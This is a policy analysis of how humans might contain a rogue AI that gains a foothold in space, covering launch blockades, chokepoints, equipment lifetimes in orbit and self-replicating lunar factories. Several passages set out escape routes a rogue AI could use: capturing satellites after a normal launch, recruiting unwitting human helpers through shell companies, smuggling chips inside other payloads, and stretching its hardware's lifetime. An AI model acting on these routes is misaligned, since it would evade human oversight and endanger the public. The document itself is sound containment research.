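The asteroid Bennu turns once every 4.3 hours, so a factory there would need few batteries. At 2.5 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, however, sunlight is 16% as strong as near Earth, so panels would have to be about six times as large for the same power. Reactors would avoid this problem, and spacecraft may carry them soon. NASA plans to launch SR-1 Freedom, a probe with a reactor, towards Mars in late 2028, although solar panels will power it for most of the trip. Humans could do little to the power supply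 in Case C, because they would have nothing nearby that could disable it.

The satellites in Case A spend the least time in darkness, but ground-based lasers and other spacecraft can reach them. A spacecraft that latched onto one could turn its panels away from the Sun without breaking anything. This would be a variation on the towing China has already done with its own satellites. It would affect only one of the 300 satellites, whereas the kind of kill switch Leicht wants would reach them all.

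Case B is the easiest to deprive of power, as long as it has neither a reactor nor a well-lit ridge. A capable AI would know this before it chose a site, so humans would do better to control access to reactors and well-lit ridges early than to rely on nightfall to cut off its power.

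## Blocking launches and resupply

A blockade stops cargo before it leaves Earth, so humans would need neither a weapon in space nor a way into the foothold's software. But it would have to stop even small shipments, because a few racks of chips could matter a great deal to a small foothold.

### From the factory to orbit

Suppose the AI in Case A wants to add 26 satellites to its constellation of 300. Starship carried that many Starlink V3s, SpaceX's newest internet satellites, on each of its last two flights, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). People on Earth would have to obtain the parts, assemble the satellites, get a licence, fuel the rocket and launch it from a pad. They might help the AI willingly or without knowing whom they were working for.

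A few companies or countries dominate the supply of some parts and materials. The Journal of Space Commerce, a trade newsletter, reports that in April 2026 two companies, Tesat and CACI, delivered 63 laser terminals for a single launch. It also cites an estimate that China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and notes that China restricted exports of the heavier ones in April 2025. A state can therefore hinder the space industry by withholding parts or materials. But this takes months to work if manufacturers hold stocks, and it has no effect on satellites already finished.

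Closing the assembly plant works faster. PwC's *Strengthening America's space supply chain* found that American space companies have raised output mainly by using existing plants more intensively. Few other plants would therefore have room to take over the work.

An American launch also needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, and the satellites need permission from the FCC to use radio frequencies. SpaceX lists its dependence on both agencies among the risks in its stock-market filing, according to Moneywise (2026). An agency can suspend a licence simply by sending a letter, but the suspension works only if the company obeys.

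Limits on yearly launches are too high to restrain a foothold. American environmental approvals allow up to 145 Starship launches a year, 25 from Texas and 120 from Florida. Case A would need about ten, or 7% of one year's allowance. The limits would constrain only much larger plans, such as Jeff Pu's 5 GW of orbital data centres, which would take more than eight years to launch at the maximum rate.

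Propellant is easier to block because the quantities are so large. One Starship launch uses 4,500 tonnes of liquid oxygen and methane, according to Forethought. Delivering all of it by road in 20-tonne tankers would take 225 trips, and police could stop the tankers at the gate. Propellant for a small rocket would be harder to block because it takes only a few lorryloads.

Launch pads are scarcer than factories or fuel. All 21 orbital launches in October 2026 left from nine spaceports and one platform in the Yellow Sea, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Falcon 9 летает всё реже, но это самая востребованная ракета октября* (2026). Losing one pad can cut off a country's access to a destination. In November 2025, a launch at Baikonur in Kazakhstan damaged the only pad from which Russia could send crews and cargo to the International Space Station. Russia committed heavy resources to the repair,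 but the pad did not launch another cargo craft until March 2026, according to Behind the Black's *Three launches today from three continents and three nations* (2026).

A government could stop launches from a pad by disconnecting its electricity, and reverse this by switching the power back on. Removing the pad's transformers and switchgear would stop launches for longer. The space industry sometimes faces extremely long waits for this equipment, according to Breaking Defense's *Capacity gap for 9 specialized components gnarls space supply chain* (2026).

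Once a rocket lifts off, there is almost no time left to act. On 13 November Starship's upper stage finished its first long engine burn just over eight minutes into the flight, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (2026). The one remaining option is to destroy the rocket in flight. The booster on the same flight veered offshore and set off its flight termination system, explosives that break up a rocket before it can endanger people, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026). Xinhua, however, described the end of the booster as a splashdown. The fragments of a rocket that breaks up this early fall back to Earth instead of staying in orbit. But destroying a rocket is a use of force, and whoever controls the rocket would probably control the explosives too.

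New satellites for Case A would not have to dock or land anywhere, so humans would have no chance to stop them on arrival. Cargo for a larger structure is more vulnerable. When the Russian cargo craft reached orbit in March 2026, an antenna of its automatic docking system failed to unfold, and the cosmonauts on the station prepared to steer the craft in by remote control.

### Who launches the world's cargo

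American and Chinese rockets account for most of the world's orbital launches. The launch figures below include failures and come from *Global Orbital Space Launches*, a yearly count by the consultancy BryceTech. The masses come from *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages, which the astronomer Jonathan McDowell maintains.

| Country | Orbital launches, 2025 | Payload mass, 2026 to late September |
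|---|---|---|
| United States | 193 | 1,811 t (85%) |
| China | 93 | 215 t (10%) |
| Russia | 17 | 59 t (3%) |
| All others | 22 | 36 t (2%) |

SpaceX accounts for most of the American total. It made 165 of the 325 launches in 2025 and lifted about 2,225 of 2,712 tonnes, or 82%. BryceTech estimates some satellites' masses because their owners don't publish them, and other counts for the same year are several hundred tonnes higher. For 2026, iXBT's *«Аномалия в матрице»* (2026) puts SpaceX's share at about 80% by mid-October, but gives no source.

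SpaceX's dominance has slipped a little when measured in satellites. It launched 85% of all spacecraft in 2025, but other companies launched 31% in the second quarter of 2026, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026). World launch traffic is no longer growing, with 279 launches by the end of November, four fewer than a year earlier, according to iXBT's *Россия провела три космических запуска в ноябре, США — 12, Китай — 11* (2026).

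Few heavy rockets are flying. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy flew once in October, and the American Vulcan, the European Ariane 64 and Starship flew once each in November. Blue Origin's New Glenn, which can lift 45 tonnes to low orbit, was grounded in June. The company promised then to resume flights by the end of the year, according to a headline on Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026), but New Glenn does not appear in iXBT's launch lists for October and November. China's planned 150-tonne rocket, Long March 9, is not due to fly before 2030, according to Forethought.

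Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. After the November flight, SpaceX caught a returning upper stage with the arms of its launch tower for the first time, a step towards reusing the whole rocket. But SpaceX has not yet refuelled a Starship in orbit, which it needs to do before one can land on the Moon. Starship could therefore deliver satellites for Case A now, but could not yet land the 100-tonne factory of Case B.

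SpaceX is also moving its business onto this one vehicle. Its next satellites are too large for its older rockets, according to The Space Review, and an executive said in 2025 that Falcon launches would probably peak in 2025 or 2026 (Space4Peace's *SpaceX, China drive new record for orbital launches in 2025*). Within a few years, grounding a single type of rocket could stop most of the mass humans send to orbit.

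The concentration of launch capacity makes a blockade feasible. If the US government closed SpaceX's pads in Texas, Florida and California, it would stop about four fifths of the mass the world launches into space, and it would not need any other country's consent. The pads in Florida and California are on federal land, so officials could block access to them.

The remaining fifth, about 487 tonnes lifted by other companies' rockets in 2025, could still supply a foothold. If a satellite with one rack of AI chips weighed 3 tonnes, a rough assumption, that would be enough for about 160 satellites a year, more than half of Case A. A blockade of SpaceX alone would slow a foothold's growth but could not stop it.

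### If the launcher is the problem

A blockade that depends on one company fails if that company has lost control of its own AI. SpaceX bought xAI, the laboratory that makes the Grok models, on 2 February 2026, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), a blog post about the company's filing. The filing, SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), describes the purchase as uniting rockets and a worldwide network with AI development, and SpaceX expects the combination to help put huge numbers of AI satellites into orbit. If one of xAI's models went rogue, it would start inside the company that builds, launches and runs the satellites.

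The model could let SpaceX launch its data-centre satellites as planned and take them over later. It would then not need a secret launch, which would be difficult to organise because crews have to fuel the rocket and prepare the pad. Until someone noticed the takeover, every launch would look normal, and the company would have strong commercial reasons to continue.

Shareholders probably could not stop it, because SpaceX expected to be a "controlled company" after its listing, meaning that one person or group has more than half the votes (Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026)).

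The government could still act, but it would have to ground a company it relies on. *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warned that such a concentrated market reduces the government's bargaining power. Schill (2026), a US Space Force officer, argues that dependable access to space now depends less on direct government control than on how well the government helps companies launch quickly. Focusing on faster launches may be good policy in normal times, but it leaves officials with less practice at stopping them.

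A state could also lose control of an AI. The AI might run parts of the state's armed forces, or the state's leaders might refuse to admit that a national project had gone wrong. Other countries could stop selling the state parts, but they could not close its spaceports without attacking its territory. If that state were the United States, a blockade by every other country would not stop SpaceX from launching. China would be nearly as hard to cut off because it has its own rockets and chipmakers.

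### OneWeb and the space station

The clearest case of a state refusing to launch a customer's cargo came in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. The British company OneWeb had 36 internet satellites at Baikonur, ready to fly on a Russian rocket. Russia's space agency demanded a guarantee that no military would use them and insisted the British government sell its stake in the company. OneWeb refused, and the launch did not take place.

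OneWeb then bought launches from SpaceX, its competitor, and from India. Flights resumed about seven months after the refusal, and within roughly a year of it the company had enough satellites in orbit for worldwide coverage. Russia kept the 36 satellites that were already at Baikonur, but it could not stop OneWeb from reaching orbit while other countries were selling launches.

Three accidental failures of supply flights within eight months had an effect similar to a partial blockade of the International Space Station. The flights lost were an American Cygnus in October 2014, a Russian Progress in April 2015 and a SpaceX Dragon in June 2015. After the third failure, NASA said the crew had enough supplies for several months. Another Progress arrived a week later, and nobody had to abandon the station.

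Other flights got through between the failures, so the station still received some deliveries. It coped because it had reserves and several suppliers flying different vehicles, so one accident did not ground them all. A foothold could do the same by bringing spare parts and finding more than one launcher.

The station also depends on resupply much more than a foothold of machines would, because its crew constantly needs food and other supplies, while a rack of chips needs nothing from Earth until something breaks. If a crewed station could keep operating after three lost deliveries, a blockade of a few months would have little effect on Case A.

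### Chokepoints between the Earth and the Moon

If a launch succeeded, humans might try to stop the cargo on the way. Daily Galaxy's *The Moon Is Turning Into a Strategic Battleground* (2026) claims that traffic to the Moon could be blockaded much like a sea lane. It attributes the idea to an unnamed "recent analysis". Its evidence is a Space.com article with comments from Peter Garretson and Marc Feldman, who directs a centre for the study of crime and piracy in space.

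Feldman compares the region with the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran blocked this year, arguing that all lunar travel must pass through a few points. Garretson thinks a blockade is possible, but says only "maybe" when asked if one could someday seriously affect the world economy. According to the article, a blockader could operate without a physical barrier by interfering with navigation and communications or holding key orbital positions.

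The comparison with Hormuz exaggerates how narrow the route is. The Strait is about 40 km wide at its narrowest, and a tanker can't go around it. The Moon's gravity dominates a region about 60,000 km in radius, and a spacecraft can enter it from many directions if it accepts a longer trip or burns more propellant. Ordinary traffic will tend to bunch together on the routes that take less time or propellant, but an AI that wanted to get one important cargo through could take a less convenient one.

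The bottlenecks are the launch pad that cargo has to leave from and, in Case B, the landing area near the factory. A spacecraft stationed over the lunar south pole could watch for arrivals and jam a lander's navigation signals or its link to Earth. Jamming would work better against a lander that needed outside help than against one that could steer by its own cameras.

Humans would also have to track cargo on its way to the foothold. Sonntag (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers as a Dual-Use Technology*, says that observers have only limited and intermittent views of anything beyond geostationary orbit. Sensors would detect the launch, but they might lose track of a small craft that changed course on the way to the Moon. Sonntag recommends a network of radars and telescopes to close this gap. A lunar blockade would need that network in place before it began.

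### Mass drivers

An industry on the Moon might eventually send out cargo without rockets from Earth by using a mass driver, a long electric launcher that accelerates a payload along a track with magnetic fields. The engine stays on the ground, so the payload needs propellant only for small course corrections and perhaps a short burn to enter its final orbit. The American physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed the idea and demonstrated a model in the 1970s. American and Chinese aircraft carriers already launch planes with a related system.

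The Moon's weak gravity and lack of air make launches easier. To escape the Moon, a payload has to reach about 2.4 km/s, which takes 0.79 kWh of energy per kilogram. A 20 kW supply, the size of the reactor NASA wants on the Moon, could launch about 110 tonnes a year if half the electricity were lost as heat.

The track would be harder for a small factory to build than the power supply. At an acceleration of 100 times Earth's gravity, the payload needs 2.9 km of track to reach escape speed. If the AI in Case B spread its whole 100-tonne factory along that distance, it would have about 35 kg per metre for magnets, supports and power equipment. Higher acceleration would shorten the track, but fragile cargo would be less likely to survive. A factory would therefore probably have to grow many times larger before it could build the track, and until then it would need rockets to send anything out.

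Sonntag is more optimistic. He argues that the main obstacle is the lack of guaranteed customers, not technical feasibility, and he wants the US government to promise to buy lunar material. But he also rates the efficient superconducting type of mass driver as immature, and says that the most developed type, the railgun, wears out its rails quickly. Nobody has built a mass driver of any type on the Moon.

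A mass driver also wouldn't help Case B's factory get around a blockade, because the factory needs chips from Earth and the mass driver can only launch what the Moon produces. It would be more useful to Case A. The Moon could supply Case A's satellites with solar panels, radiators or propellant without using any spaceport that humans control, so an Earth blockade could stop only the chips.

Only a few polar sites on the Moon can send material directly to low Earth orbit, according to Sonntag. These sites get sunlight and probably have ice nearby. He wants the United States to occupy them early, which would give it practical control without ownership. Occupying them could also keep out a rogue AI. But by Sonntag's reasoning, an AI that arrived first would have the same control and be hard to displace. It would also be armed, since the machine that sends material to orbit could throw weapons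 at Earth with little warning.

Case C has no chokepoint of this kind, so humans would have to stop the seed factory before it left Earth.

### Disguised cargo and human helpers

Inspectors could check many of the satellites launched each year. NASA counts 4,577 spacecraft launched in 2025, about 70% of them Starlinks, which leaves roughly 1,370 others, or fewer than four a day. SpaceX builds Starlinks in large, similar batches, so inspectors could watch the production lines instead of opening every satellite. But governments would have to let outsiders examine their military satellites, and many would refuse.

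A satellite built to run a whole rack of AI chips would be hard to disguise because it needs very large solar panels and radiators. Loose chips are much easier to hide. The factory in Case B could supply its own panels, housings and cooling, so its helpers would only need to smuggle the chips, packed inside a scientific instrument or a lander's electronics. X-rays might find them, but someone would have to insist on the scan, and the owner could plausibly object that the payload was too delicate.

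An AI could avoid disguise by taking over legitimate satellites that already carried chips. A blockade would then have to include orbital data centres that companies had launched for ordinary customers. It would also have to account for servicing spacecraft already in orbit, which an AI might be able to capture and use to move or repair other satellites without any new launch. One such spacecraft is Northrop Grumman's Mission Robotics Vehicle, which SpaceX launched in July 2026 with three pods meant to extend the lives of other satellites, according to Milbank's *Space Business Review* (2026).

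A rogue AI could probably find human helpers more easily than it could hide a launch. It could pay a supplier through a shell company, or pose as a customer with an unusual research project, and most of its helpers would believe they were doing normal work. The illegal Starlink terminals in Iran show that people can smuggle small hardware across a border. Smuggling it into orbit is harder, because early-warning satellites can detect the heat of a rocket's engines and investigators can trace the launch to the rocket's owner.

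The shortage of launches would also slow the helpers. Rides to orbit are becoming harder to secure, according to a report by the investment firm Space Capital, described in the Tribune's *Global Space Investment set to cross USD 100 billion for first time* (2026). SpaceX has stopped accepting bookings for shared launches beyond late 2028. A new customer in a hurry would attract attention, so helpers might do better to hide their cargo in a satellite that already has a launch booked.

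### States that refuse to join

The same shortage pushes countries to build their own rockets, which makes a blockade harder every year to organise. Space Capital says that countries that spent a decade renting access to orbit are now paying to own it. In the third quarter of 2026, the Indian company Skyroot put its first rocket into orbit, and Germany's Isar Aerospace became the first commercial company to reach orbit from Western Europe. Seven private companies in China flew eight types of rocket in 2025, according to Aviation Week. Iran, Israel and South Korea also launched rockets that year.

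A government might break the blockade because it doubted the evidence that an AI was out of control. If the accusation came from Washington, officials in Beijing might see it as an attempt to ground their space programme and preserve the American lead in rockets. A rogue AI could encourage that suspicion. It could also offer a government technology in return for a launch, whereas OneWeb needed only money to find new launchers.

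Small launchers could not quickly carry a constellation like Case A into orbit, but they could carry chips. An effective blockade would therefore need the consent of almost every country that can reach orbit, including those that launch little mass. The United States and China could enforce it more easily if they agreed, because few countries would want to defy both. Who would have the legal authority to order it is a separate question.

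A blockade also has to cover launches at sea. A ship can launch a small rocket far from any guarded spaceport, and such launches are already routine enough that one from the Yellow Sea appeared in October's launch count. Navies could stop a suspicious ship, but they would have to identify it before liftoff.

### The cost of grounding everyone

If humans couldn't tell which cargo was safe, they could stop all launches. The losses would be small at first, since most satellites already in orbit would keep working. The ban would need exceptions because space-station crews need food and a way home and could not wait long for either.

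Starlink would decline gradually under a launch blockade. It had 10.3 million subscribers when SpaceX filed to go public, according to Via Satellite, and more than 11,000 second-generation satellites were in orbit by November 2026. If each lasts about five years, the lifetime Forethought uses, roughly 2,200 would need replacing every year. A blockade of a few months would do little harm, but one of several years would end service for many customers.

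The companies would suffer sooner. Investors put 92.5 billion dollars into the space economy in the first nine months of 2026, according to Space Capital, and much of that investment depends on regular launches. Pressure to make exceptions to the launch ban would grow every month, and each exception would give the AI's helpers another opportunity to resupply it.

The length of a total launch halt is a more serious problem than its monthly cost. Forethought assumes that orbital data centres will last about as long as Starlink satellites. A halt long enough to wear out Case A would therefore also wear out most of Starlink and other satellites of a similar age, which people use every day.

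A selective blockade would avoid much of this damage. Governments could ban new AI satellites, inspect everything else and let ordinary communications and weather satellites fly. But most of that traffic comes from SpaceX, so if the rogue AI had come from xAI, inspectors would have to work inside SpaceX's factories without relying on the company's own records.

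## How long equipment in space lasts without resupply

Even a perfect blockade would leave the AI with everything it already had in space. If the AI only wanted to survive, humans would have to keep the blockade going until that equipment wore out. For the satellites in Case A, the best available estimate is that half of the chips would still work after about seven years.

### What wears out

AI chips will probably fail faster than anything else on a data-centre satellite. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) lists failure rates for the parts of a hypothetical 1 MW orbital data centre. These rates are planning assumptions, since nobody has operated such a data centre. The table compares some of them with Forethought's figures.

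| Part | Lost per year | Left after five years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 9% | 62% | Forethought, from a cluster on the ground |
| AI chips in 5 kW modules | 12% | 53% | Turyshev's assumption |
| Commercial silicon panels | 8% of output | 66% | Forethought's model |
| Space-grade panels | 0.18% of output | 99% | Forethought, from one Chinese satellite |
| Battery modules | 4% | 82% | Turyshev's assumption |
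| Steering, flight-computer and thruster units | 2.5% | 88% | Turyshev's assumption |

Solar panels lose output because radiation damages their cells. Forethought expects orbital data centres to use commercial silicon cells, as Starlink does. These cost $0.20 to $0.50 per watt, compared with $50 to $100 for space-grade cells. Cells for a 100 kW satellite would therefore cost at most $50,000 instead of at least $5 million, and a company that plans to replace its satellites after five years has little reason to pay more. The 8% may be too low for poorly protected panels, since some small satellites with very little cover glass lost 10 to 15% of their output in their first six months.

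Batteries wear out as they charge and discharge. Forethought estimates about 30,000 cycles over five years in an ordinary low orbit. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes through Earth's shadow only during a short season each year, so its batteries would go through fewer than 7,000 cycles in the same time. The AI could reduce the wear further by idling its chips in shadow.

The wheels that turn a spacecraft are a common point of failure, although many run for 15 years. The electronics that drive them can fail much sooner. Link, a robotic spacecraft built by the American company Katalyst Space, lost the use of two of its three wheels in July 2026, within weeks of launch. According to The Space Review's *Learning from a satellite servicing mission’s failure* (2026), heat had burned out switches that controlled the first of the two, and the wheels themselves had not broken. Engineers regained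 control with the thrusters, but this used up the propellant Link needed for its mission.

Propellant should last longer than the chips if nothing goes wrong. Turyshev's formula gives a satellite's yearly propellant use by multiplying its mass by the change in speed it needs each year and dividing by the thruster's exhaust speed. If a Case A satellite weighs 3 tonnes, needs 10 to 50 m/s a year and has an exhaust speed of about 15 km/s, it uses 2 to 10 kg a year. A 50 kg reserve would last 5 to 25 years, so the thrusters might wear out first, since those on Starlink satellites have a rated life of five years.

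Data-centre satellites may also carry propellant for their own disposal. Starcloud says in a filing to the FCC that its planned satellites will have enough propellant to raise their orbits, avoid collisions and re-enter the atmosphere at the end of their lives. A rogue AI could use the disposal propellant to stay in orbit.

On the Moon, dust and temperature changes add to the wear. Lunar dust clings to surfaces, and its grains are sharp because no wind or water has rounded them. It can cover panels and radiators and grind down joints, and the factory in Case B would stir it up whenever it dug. Away from the poles, the ground warms and cools by more than 200°C about twelve times a year. Parts made of different materials expand by different amounts, which gradually cracks the connections between them. Robots could clean the panels and replace some parts, but no machine has mined the Moon for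 years on end, so any estimate of how fast the factory would wear out is conjecture.

### Case A after five years

Suppose the 300 satellites start with exactly enough power for their 21,600 GPUs. If 9% of the GPUs fail each year, about 13,500 (62%) still work after five years. By then the panels produce 66% of their original power, which is more than the 62% the surviving GPUs need, so the constellation keeps 62% of its computing capacity.

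Whichever has declined further, the chips or the panels, limits computing capacity, because chips that have failed no longer need power. Multiplying the two percentages would therefore give too low a figure, 41%. If only 5% of the chips failed each year, 77% would survive five years, and the panels would set the limit at 66%. Forethought assumes that builders would avoid this by making the panels 1.5 times as large as needed at launch.

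Satellites can't share power, so the match between working chips and available power would not be perfect. By chance, about a quarter of the satellites would have more working chips than their panels could run, but usually only a few more.

When a whole satellite fails, its working chips are lost too, so here the share of satellites left does have to be multiplied by the share of computing each one retains. Turyshev thinks a long-lived data centre should lose no more than 1 to 3% of its 100 kW units a year. At 3%, 86% of the satellites would remain after five years and the constellation would keep 54% of its computing. At 10%, a rate Turyshev considers too high for an industry to grow, it would keep 37%.

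*Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a paper on the economics of such satellites, gives a formula for the total computing that equipment delivers before it fails:

total computing = initial computing × (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

λ is the rate of permanent loss and T is the time. With chips failing at 9% a year and satellites at 3%, λ is about 0.125 per year. However long it ran, Case A would deliver the equivalent of eight years at full strength, and nearly half of that in the first five years. A blockade therefore does little to limit what the AI can compute early on, when it is most dangerous.

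### Why the failure rate in orbit is unknown

Forethought's 9% yearly loss is based on Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. If every failure had destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would be about 17%, so 9% assumes that roughly half of them did. Forethought says that the 9% also covers mechanical faults and short circuits caused by radiation, but a cluster on the ground is not exposed to that radiation.

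Conditions in orbit could make the rate higher or lower. Orbit has no dust or humidity, but it has more radiation, and many orbits bring repeated heating and cooling. The first H100 reached orbit in November 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum, so no chip of this kind has a long flight record. Half the chips would be gone in three and a half years if the true rate were double Forethought's figure, and in 15 years if it were half.

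An AI that only had to survive could keep running after losing most of its chips. If its model fitted on eight GPUs, a satellite with 72 would on average still have eight working after 23 years at Forethought's failure rate. This probably overestimates how long the chips would last, because it assumes a constant failure rate, whereas old equipment tends to fail faster. The steering and thrusters might also fail long before the 23 years are up.

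### How long the orbit lasts

Traces of air slow a satellite at 550 km. Its thrusters can easily make up for this, but once they stop working, the satellite sinks, slowly at first and then faster as the air gets thicker.

A dead Starlink satellite takes more than four years to fall from 550 km when solar activity is at its lowest, but only a few months from 480 km. Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president of Starlink engineering, gave these figures in *SpaceX lowering orbits of 4,400 Starlink satellites for safety's sake* (2026). SpaceX is moving the 4,400 satellites to 480 km this year so that dead ones fall sooner.

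When the Sun is more active, its ultraviolet light heats the upper atmosphere more and makes it expand, which increases drag. The software company a.i. solutions simulated satellites falling from 480 and 550 km, with starting dates from 2024 to 2028. The falls took longer as the Sun became quieter, and a satellite that started at 480 km late in the period stayed up longer than one that started at 550 km early in it. Solar activity will be declining when SpaceX launches its first Starmind satellites, so they would fall slowly.

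Solar storms can bring satellites down much faster, but mainly those in very low orbits. In February 2022, a moderate storm destroyed 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites that were still at 210 km. Starlinks already at 550 km used their thrusters to stay up.

An AI with working thrusters could also raise its satellites' orbits. Raising a 3-tonne satellite from 550 to 600 km would take about 6 kg of propellant. SpaceX's licence allows altitudes up to 1,002 km, and a dead satellite that high would stay up for centuries. But Forethought estimates that the radiation dose rises from about 150 rad a year at 550 km to between 1,000 and 2,000 at 800 km. In Google's tests, the memory of its AI chip began to malfunction at 2,000 rad, which a chip would reach in about 13 years at 550 km but in one or two years at 800 km. The AI would therefore benefit only from a modest climb, because a large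 one would ruin its chips.

The Moon and asteroids have no air to slow anything down, so Cases B and C have no orbital clock.

### Spacecraft that outlived their design

NASA designed its Swift telescope to last two years, but it ran without new parts for nearly 22 before burning up over Sumatra on 4 November 2026, according to Live Science's *Swift has fallen* (2026).

The Swift satellite started at an altitude of about 600 km and had no engine to keep it there. It lost about 32 km around the first peak in solar activity, according to the National Academies' *Swift Reboost*, a presentation on the plan to save it. By June 2026 it was down to about 360 km, Eos reported. That 240 km drop had taken more than 21 years, and Swift fell the rest of the way in less than five months.

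To slow Swift's fall, its operators switched off two of its three telescopes from February to August, according to Discover Magazine's *NASA's Swift Observatory is Headed for a Fiery Re-Entry* (2026). They gave up most of its science to allow more time for Link, a spacecraft NASA had contracted to push Swift higher, but Link never attached to it.

The Hubble Space Telescope is older, but astronauts visited it on the Space Shuttle to replace parts. Without such visits, it has deteriorated. Since June 2024 it has run on a single gyroscope, a sensor that measures how it turns, with one more in reserve. NASA expects it to fall out of orbit in 2033 or 2034, according to Freedom Bunker's *NASA’s Swift Telescope’s Journey Ends After Failed $30 Million Rescue* (2026).

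These spacecraft lasted because they did modest work with durable parts. Gaofen-3, the Chinese satellite behind the space-grade row in the table, lost only about 1.4% of its solar power in eight years, but it uses expensive cells. A data-centre satellite, by contrast, is designed to run commercial chips as hard as possible until better ones replace them.

A rogue AI could change that by running only half its chips and keeping the rest as spares. If the idle chips didn't age, which is an optimistic assumption, the spares could replace every failed chip for about 11 years. The constellation would start with half the computing power but keep that much for four years longer than if it had run every chip from the start.

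### Whether a space-only AI can only lose ground

One argument for patience is that an AI holding only spacecraft can only get weaker, even if humans do no more than keep it cut off. It can't replace a satellite that humans disable or a chip that fails, while humans can repair ground stations, build new satellites and switch to cables or other services on Earth.

The argument holds for Case A because its satellites cannot manufacture anything, but it would fail if replacements could be made in space. Even without them, the decline is slow. At Forethought's rate, Case A would lose 9% of its chips in the first year and half within about seven years.

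The AI's computing would fall behind Earth's much faster than its equipment decayed. According to Forethought, new chips deliver five to ten times more computing per watt every few years. After five years, Case A would have 62% of its original computing, while a new data centre on Earth with the same power might have five to ten times the original amount.

Better software could offset the loss of hardware for a while. If an AI made its programs 10% more efficient each year, its useful output would stay level despite a 9% yearly loss of chips. The efficiency gains might be much larger at first. But software can't keep a satellite in orbit or repair a dead chip, so these gains would only postpone the decline.

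A small leak in the blockade would be enough to reverse the loss of chips. Replacing those that Case A loses in a year would take about 27 more satellites, roughly one Starship load, whether the AI launched them itself or hacked ones already in orbit.

The argument also holds only if humans can keep replacing their own losses. During a total launch halt they couldn't, and would keep their advantage only on the ground.

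## How long growth in space depends on parts made on Earth

A foothold that can build its own replacements avoids the slow decline of Case A. How far it can do this depends on its closure, the share of its equipment it can make locally. A factory with 96% closure needs 40 kg of imported parts for each tonne of new machinery. Nobody has built a factory beyond Earth orbit, so every closure figure for Cases B and C comes from a design study or an assumption.

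### What closure includes

In 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara designed a lunar factory that could build copies of itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) divided the factory's closure into matter, energy and information, meaning that it must be able to make its parts, power its work and control that work. In their design, people could help control the factory by operating the machines from Earth or by supervising the programs that operated them. A rogue AI would control its factory itself, so it would need one fewer import than the factories in these studies.

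Being able to make every kind of part is not enough. The factory must also make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

Freitas and Zachary also say that complete closure is possible only if the machines needed to make each part contain, on average, less than one new kind of part. Each new part needs machines of its own, which can add more parts to the list. If the average is half a new part, the list ends at twice its original length, and if the average is 0.9, it ends at ten times. If the average is one or more, the list never ends. The Earth's economy as a whole meets this condition, because its machines make all its machines. They said nobody knew how small an economy could be and still meet it.

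### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Some elements are very scarce on the Moon. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the full report of the NASA study, calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get the elements for a copy of itself. For each element, the formula is:

soil per kg of product = element's share of the product / (element's share of the soil × share recovered)

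Suppose the factory can recover 93% of each element. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so a product that is half iron needs about 4 kg of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up 14 parts per million, so a product with 0.5% copper would need about 370 kg of soil per kilogram. If the factory extracts all the elements from the same soil, the element that is scarcest relative to the product's needs determines how much it has to dig.

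The study tried three recipes for the factory's composition. The first contained 18 elements chosen with the Moon in mind, and getting all of them took 45 kg of soil per kilogram of product. The second, based on the average materials Americans used in 1968, had 28 elements and took 1,631 kg. The third, based on the whole of American industry, had 84 elements and took 2,984 kg. All three reached 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of product. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest, which they called "vitamins".

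Clever design can avoid some of the shortages. *Lunar Demandite* (2022), a paper on building a spacecraft from lunar resources, lists copper, sodium and the halogens (the group that includes chlorine and fluorine) as the Moon's main shortages, and suggests substitutes or recycling. Aluminium can replace copper in many wires and makes up nearly 7% of the soil on the Moon's dark plains. Alex Ellery, a space engineer in Canada, has a design for a robotic spacecraft that needs only ten basic materials, plus a small set of chemicals from Earth, including salt. A factory could reuse the salt many times, but no process recovers all of it, and every new factory would need its own supply.

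These calculations count only chemical elements. A factory can have all the iron and chromium it needs and still be unable to make a ball bearing. Full closure would require it to make all its components and the tools to make them, according to *Are self replicating machines feasible*. Each tool that engineers add to fill a gap has parts of its own, which the factory may also be unable to make.

Electronics are among the lightest parts a factory in space needs, but making them takes some of the heaviest equipment. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) explain in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* that this high-tech equipment would be expensive to launch and would take up much of the factory's effort whenever it copied itself. Importing the electronics is therefore much easier, as long as someone is willing to send them.

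### Plans for a factory on the Moon

The NASA group's factory would start as a 100-tonne "seed", about the mass of Case B. Robots would dig soil, melt it into paving and build the factory outwards under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary estimated that the seed would need between 0.47 and 11.5 MW of power. Even the lower figure is more than 23 times the output of the 20 kW reactor that NASA now wants to put on the Moon.

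The designers of the 100-tonne seed assumed that it could make its own mass in equipment each year. If all the machines worked together on each new copy, output after ten years would reach about a million tonnes a year. The designers called their component figures crude estimates and their design a proof of principle. They chose 100 tonnes partly because it fell between earlier estimates and was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed.

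The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) contains an even faster estimate. A workshop group imagined a 37-tonne lunar installation that would copy its mass driver, chemical plant and machine shop in 90 days. A machine shop can't make chips, so the estimate covers only the heavy, simple part of a factory.

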